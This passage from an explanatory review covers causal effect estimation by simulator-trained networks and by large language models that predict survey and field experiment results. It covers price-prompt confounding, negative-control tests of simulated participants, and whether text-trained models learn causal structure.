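Here ε is the largest acceptable error and δ is the acceptable failure rate. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that the definition depends on the simulator and on the set of estimators searched. They argue that the usual definition assumes infinite data and may not help someone with 50 cases, an uncertain causal graph, or a mixture of experimental and observational records. Their search can give a practical answer in such situations without a derived formula.

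The coin table shows the drawback. Suppose that X causes Y in 96% of the simulator's worlds, and we accept a failure rate of 5%. An estimator that always outputs 0.6 then meets the definition, so the effect counts as identifiable, although it is not identifiable under the usual definition. This estimator ignores the data, and in the other 4% of worlds it outputs a strong effect where there is none.

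Flaxman and colleagues are more cautious about their own method, writing that when several causal models fit the data, the only remedies are assumptions built into the simulator, real interventions, or declining to answer. On this view, the assumptions are now in the simulator, where they are harder to examine. If a study assumes no unmeasured confounding, a doctor can object that it left out patients' income. To object to an estimate from FADO, the doctor would have to argue about how often its simulator draws an arrow between two variables (35% of the time in most families), or how strong it makes the hidden confounders.

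A simulator has some advantages over a single assumption. It can give weight to many kinds of world, and anyone can inspect and change its code. FADO took about 15 hours to train on one graphics processor, so researchers could train several versions with different simulators and check whether their conclusions hold. Stith and colleagues report that nobody has published research on what makes a good simulator for causal networks. They also describe newer networks that accept partial causal knowledge from the user, such as which variables come before others, which improves the estimates considerably. A marketing team could then specify that a website visit cannot cause an email sent the week before.

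## Language models that forecast experiments

The simulators behind Do-PFN and FADO include interventions because researchers wrote their equations. A large language model instead learns from text that people wrote for other purposes. Researchers still ask these models how a message would change opinions or how a higher price would change sales, sometimes before anyone has run the experiment.

During training, a language model takes in a passage and outputs a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers adjust its parameters to reduce the log loss, which is lowest when the output matches the conditional distribution of the next token given the preceding text. This distribution reflects which words tend to follow which in text whose words no experimenter assigned. Later training makes the model follow instructions but does not turn its output into an estimate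 of what an action would do.

### Seventy survey experiments

The best-known test is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. In a typical experiment, each participant reads one of several texts, chosen at random, and then everyone answers the same questions.

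The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of a hypothetical American, one of the texts and a survey question, and collected its answer. They repeated this for many such people and took the difference between the average answers to two texts as the predicted effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for human forecasters.

The results might have been in GPT-4's training data, so the researchers looked separately at studies that were not public when that data ended. For these studies, the correlation was 0.90. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, also includes 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once. The correlations for the megastudies were lower, but about as high as those of pooled expert forecasts.

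Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that the predicted effects were around twice the real ones. As with FADO, predictions can correlate highly with the real effects and still get their sizes wrong. A campaign could still use such predictions to choose the best of several messages, but it might approve one whose real effect does not cover its cost.

### Later tests of direction and size

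Later studies mostly agree that language models are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues simulated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects, but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with weaker results on complex social issues. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated small groups discussing foreign policy, and the effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. (Coin flips would do at least that well 11% of the time.)

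Newer models still misjudge the size of effects. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) measures effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The average error of frontier models was between 1.25 and 3.9. One reason is that simulated participants resemble each other too much. Suppose a treatment raises people's answers on a seven-point scale by 0.5, and a model predicts that correctly. If the standard deviation is 1.5 among people but 0.3 among simulated participants, the true d is 0.33 and the model's is 1.67.

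Ye and colleagues then trained an existing model further (fine-tuned it), partly on the published results of 63 experiments. On experiments left out of training, its average error was 0.22, and it predicted the direction correctly in 90.5% of cases. Like the random forest for Facebook ads, this model learned from the results of experiments.

A language model can simulate realistic answers without accurately estimating how a treatment changes them. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small language models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points out of 100, about the same as simple regressions fitted to human data. But their estimates of the treatment effects were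 off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Adding examples of similar respondents to the prompt made the individual answers more accurate and the effects less accurate in eight of nine cases.

A model can predict people's responses accurately and still get a treatment's effect wrong, because people differ from each other far more than a treatment changes them. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* that a treatment effect of 5 percentage points changes a model's average squared error by only about 0.002. Training a model for accuracy therefore does little to make it get the effect right.

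They tested language models on two trials that encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. One treatment in Sweden was a payment of 200 kronor, about $20. The researchers fine-tuned four models on related trials and surveys, or on a pilot sample containing a fifth of the trial's participants, and compared the results with participants they had held out:

| Source of the estimate | Effect of the payment on vaccination (percentage points) |
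|---|---|
| Held-out participants | +4.7 |
| Four models fine-tuned on related trials and surveys | +45, +20, +8, −5 |
| The pilot sample itself | +1.6 |
| Four models fine-tuned on the pilot | +1.6 to +2.8 |

The models fine-tuned on the pilot came close to the real vaccination rates in most groups, but their predictions of the treatment effects mainly reproduced the pilot's estimates, including its errors. Across all the treatments in both trials, their errors were not detectably smaller than those of a forecast that no treatment has any effect. The human results are noisy too, so this does not prove that the models learned nothing about the effects.

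### Changing a price in a prompt

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a more specific reason for wrong effects. They asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 different prices, from zero to twice the regular price. They put the same question to about 1,000 Americans, with prices chosen at random. The share of people who would buy fell steadily as the price rose, but the model's demand curve rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was excluded.

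To find out why, the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When they raised the product's price, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. These values are correlated in real shops, but changing today's price in an experiment cannot change what the customer paid last time.

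The prompt can therefore be read as a question about what customers do when the price happens to be $4, which is P(Y | X = 4), or about what they would do if somebody set the price to $4, which is P(Y | do(X = 4)). A model trained mostly on observational data will tend to answer the first question.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A cola and its competitor each cost either $2 or $4. The competitor costs $2 half the time and $4 the other half, and the two products have the same price 90% of the time.

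| | Competitor costs $2 | Competitor costs $4 | Average when the price is found | Average when the price is set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cola costs $2 | 50% buy | 90% buy | 54% | 70% |
| Cola costs $4 | 10% buy | 50% buy | 46% | 30% |

Raising the cola's price would cut purchases by 40 points, but a model that infers the competitor's price from the cola's would predict a drop of 8. Both figures average the same purchase rates with different weights, as in the drug example at the start. Here the confounder is the competitor's price, which the prompt does not mention.

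### Adding details and describing the experiment

Adjustment is the usual remedy for confounding, and a researcher can imitate it by specifying more details in the prompt. Gui and Toubia found that describing each customer's age, income and so on improved the demand curve but did not correct it. Specifying the competitor's price caused a new problem. In their Coca-Cola example, simulated customers bought the product if it cost no more than the competitor's and refused if it cost more, because the prompt had drawn attention to a comparison that real shoppers often ignore. As the number of facts about each customer increased from 14 to 30, the error first fell and then rose. Unlike adjusting for a variable in an ordinary dataset, adding one to a prompt changes the behaviour being measured.

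Their preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt, including the fact that the price is random and the range it comes from. Researchers normally hide this from human participants. Describing it made all the GPT models they tested more accurate, by between 1% and more than 60%. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's answers about other types of product, with and without this description. The table shows the average gap between the model's purchase rate and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

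| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary prompt | Prompt describing the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Fine-tuned on survey answers | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned on survey answers and Amazon purchase records | 0.23 | 0.12 |

The original model did very badly, since answering "50%" every time could never be off by more than 0.5. Fine-tuning on experimental data helped far more than rewording the prompt. The last row supports Gui and Toubia's explanation best. The Amazon records include purchases but not refusals, and adding them did much more damage when the prompts did not distinguish them from the experimental data.

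The two prompts also differ in the role they assign. The ordinary prompt tells the model to act as a customer, while the other tells it to act as an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement could come from this change of role. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the demand task with newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that explaining the experimental design was enough to align them with people. In two more complex tasks, where participants had to guess what others knew or would do, the models also needed guidance on how to reason. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) raises the objection that a simulated shopper who knows about the experiment may no longer resemble an ordinary shopper.

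### Simulated people who change between groups

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, tested for the same problem in simulated conversations, using models such as Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4. A simulated person of a given age and sex talked about a book with an AI agent, which was positive about the book in one version and negative in the other. Afterwards, they asked the simulated person about their race, citizenship and political party, and whether they had already heard of the book. An agent's opinion of a book cannot change any of these, so a difference between the two versions means the model was simulating different kinds of people.

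Epidemiologists call outcomes of this kind negative controls. Lin and colleagues measured the difference by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If 40% of simulated people are Democrats after one conversation and 55% after the other, and the rest are Republicans, the distance is 0.15. They found substantial differences for most models, both in these conversations and in a survey where a leading statement came before the question. Part of the distance comes from sampling, because two small samples will differ a little even if the populations are the same.

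They then added the simulated person's own answers to the prompt, a few at a time, using the same details in both versions. General facts such as region, income and education sometimes made the two groups less alike. Questions closely related to the topic usually made them more alike, and the estimated effect settled after a few rounds. An estimate can settle on the wrong value, so this stability is weaker evidence than a comparison with real people.

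In a version with films, the two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift. Lin and colleagues expected this, because a model that is better at guessing the unstated context will also guess more about it from the treatment. If they are right, more capable models will not necessarily drift less.

*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that even replacing "male" with "female" in a patient's description, a precise edit to the text, can change more than the patient's gender in the model's interpretation of the prompt. "Setting" someone's obesity raises a similar difficulty because that one label covers several different actions.

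### What text contains

Language models resemble other predictive models trained on observational data, but their training text, unlike the tables in earlier sections, includes statements about causes. A library, unlike a table of women's hormone use and heart attacks, includes the result of the Women's Health Initiative and many explanations of why the earlier cohort studies went wrong.

The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not settle what a language model can learn, because a sentence reporting a trial adds information from outside the observational data. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that scientific writing contains many such sentences, and that their patterns reflect real causes because the writers understood those causes. It cites work by Kıcıman and colleagues in which GPT-4 did substantially better than chance at identifying which of two named variables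 causes the other.

A model that relies on such statements repeats the writers' mistakes. Trained only on text from before 2002, it would probably have predicted that hormones protect the heart, because most doctors who wrote about the subject thought so.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Causal Parrots* that language models are not causal. They describe a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are causal facts about some other system. For example, the other system might consist of altitude and temperature, where altitude affects temperature. The meta model describes texts, and one of its variables is whether a text mentions that altitude affects temperature. A language model can learn that this statement usually follows a question about altitude and temperature, and so answer correctly without representing how temperature changes with altitude. On this view, the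 model recites causal knowledge as a parrot would, and the models tested in 2023 did not do even this well.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that training itself resembles experimentation, because a model is trained on the same words in a huge range of contexts and so learns which changes to a passage alter what comes next and which don't. But an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. In a collection of texts, passages that mention a higher price also differ in other ways, and Gui and Toubia's results show that models pick up those differences too.

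*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that even a model with a correct causal graph is not guaranteed to calculate effects correctly if it has learned the observational distribution incorrectly. In the kidney stone example, someone who knew that stone size was the confounder would still need to know how common large stones were to calculate the treatment's effect.

### What a good agent must have learned

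Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what must be true of an agent that makes good decisions however its environment changes. The agent chooses an action to maximize utility, and its regret is how much less utility it gets than the best action would give. Their theorem assumes that the action does not affect the other variables that determine utility, and that the best action depends on the environment.

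They prove that if such an agent has low regret under every mixture of interventions on the environment, then for almost all decision problems, someone who knew how the agent would choose under each intervention could work out an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its utility, including both the graph and the probabilities. The error in this model shrinks to zero as the regret does.

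The coin table shows how the proof works. An agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0. It knows that, with probability q, a device will set Y to 0, and that otherwise the device will set X to 1 and leave Y alone. Let p stand for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The chance that Y is 1 is (1 − q)p, so the agent should switch its bet from 1 to 0 when

(1 − q)p = 1/2, or p = 1 / (2(1 − q))

If X causes Y, p is 0.8 and the agent should switch at q = 0.375. If X has no effect on Y, p is 0.5 and the agent should switch as soon as q is above zero. So an observer can raise q gradually, note where the agent switches, and calculate p. If the agent sometimes makes bets that are up to 0.1 worse than the best one, the calculated p will lie between 0.73 and 0.89 when the true p is 0.8.

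The theorem assumes an agent that makes good decisions under every intervention. A low loss on text does not establish that a model does this, so the theorem does not show that models trained on text have learned causal models. An agent that relied on a predictive model fitted to the coin table would switch at 0.375 even in the worlds where it should switch at once. The theorem also does not specify how the agent got its knowledge, which could have come from experiments or from reading about them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a companion result for agents that can reach many different goals. Its premise is also about what the agent can do, not how it was trained.

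The theorem also does not distinguish memorizing answers from having a causal model. A system that had memorized the right answer to every question about interventions in some domain would meet the premise, and its answers would contain a causal model of that domain. The practical question is whether a language model's answers stay correct for interventions that its training text does not describe.

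### Evidence for and against recital

GPT-4 could not have read the results of the unpublished studies in Hewitt and colleagues' archive, so it was not simply repeating them. It could still have repeated general claims it had read, such as which kinds of argument tend to persuade Americans. A model may also fail to reproduce the results of a trial that is in its training data. OLMo 2's publicly released training data include the Swedish vaccination trial, yet Batistoni and colleagues found that the model did not reproduce the trial's results.

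In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. The models' ratings then matched people's less closely, by an amount that varied between models. This drop would be expected if the original agreement came partly from text the models had seen before. But the study compared ratings of scenarios and did not estimate the effects of treatments.

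Li and Ji edited three of the climate messages used as treatments, reversing their persuasive point but keeping their structure. The predicted effects on belief and on support for climate policies generally fell, as they should if the output depended on what the message argued. The predicted effects on action showed no consistent pattern. Belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action in the human data (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 or more in the simulated data. The models seem to have predicted action from attitude, although this result comes from small models that were already old when the study appeared.

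The clearest evidence about interventions comes from *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026), which trained small language models from scratch on simulated causal worlds, using only questions about interventions. Each prompt contained four records from a world and a question about what would happen to Y if X were set to some value. In the 50 test worlds, raising X always raised Y, but a hidden confounder made the two negatively correlated.

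| Records in the prompt | Correct direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observational | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observational, two experimental | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experimental | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model's failure with observational records alone is unsurprising. In the second row, however, the prompt also contained experimental evidence, and the model's predictions still often followed the correlation. Doubling the number of experimental records did not help much, but deleting the observational records from the prompt did, without retraining. Training on interventions had taught the model to use experimental evidence, but observational records in the prompt suppressed this ability.

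These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and worked with numbers instead of prose, but Gui and Toubia's results fit the same pattern. GPT-4o-mini gave better answers about prices when the prompt described the experiment, which suggests that it had learned something about how shoppers respond to a price change. It did not use that knowledge reliably when the prompt could also be read as describing an ordinary observation.
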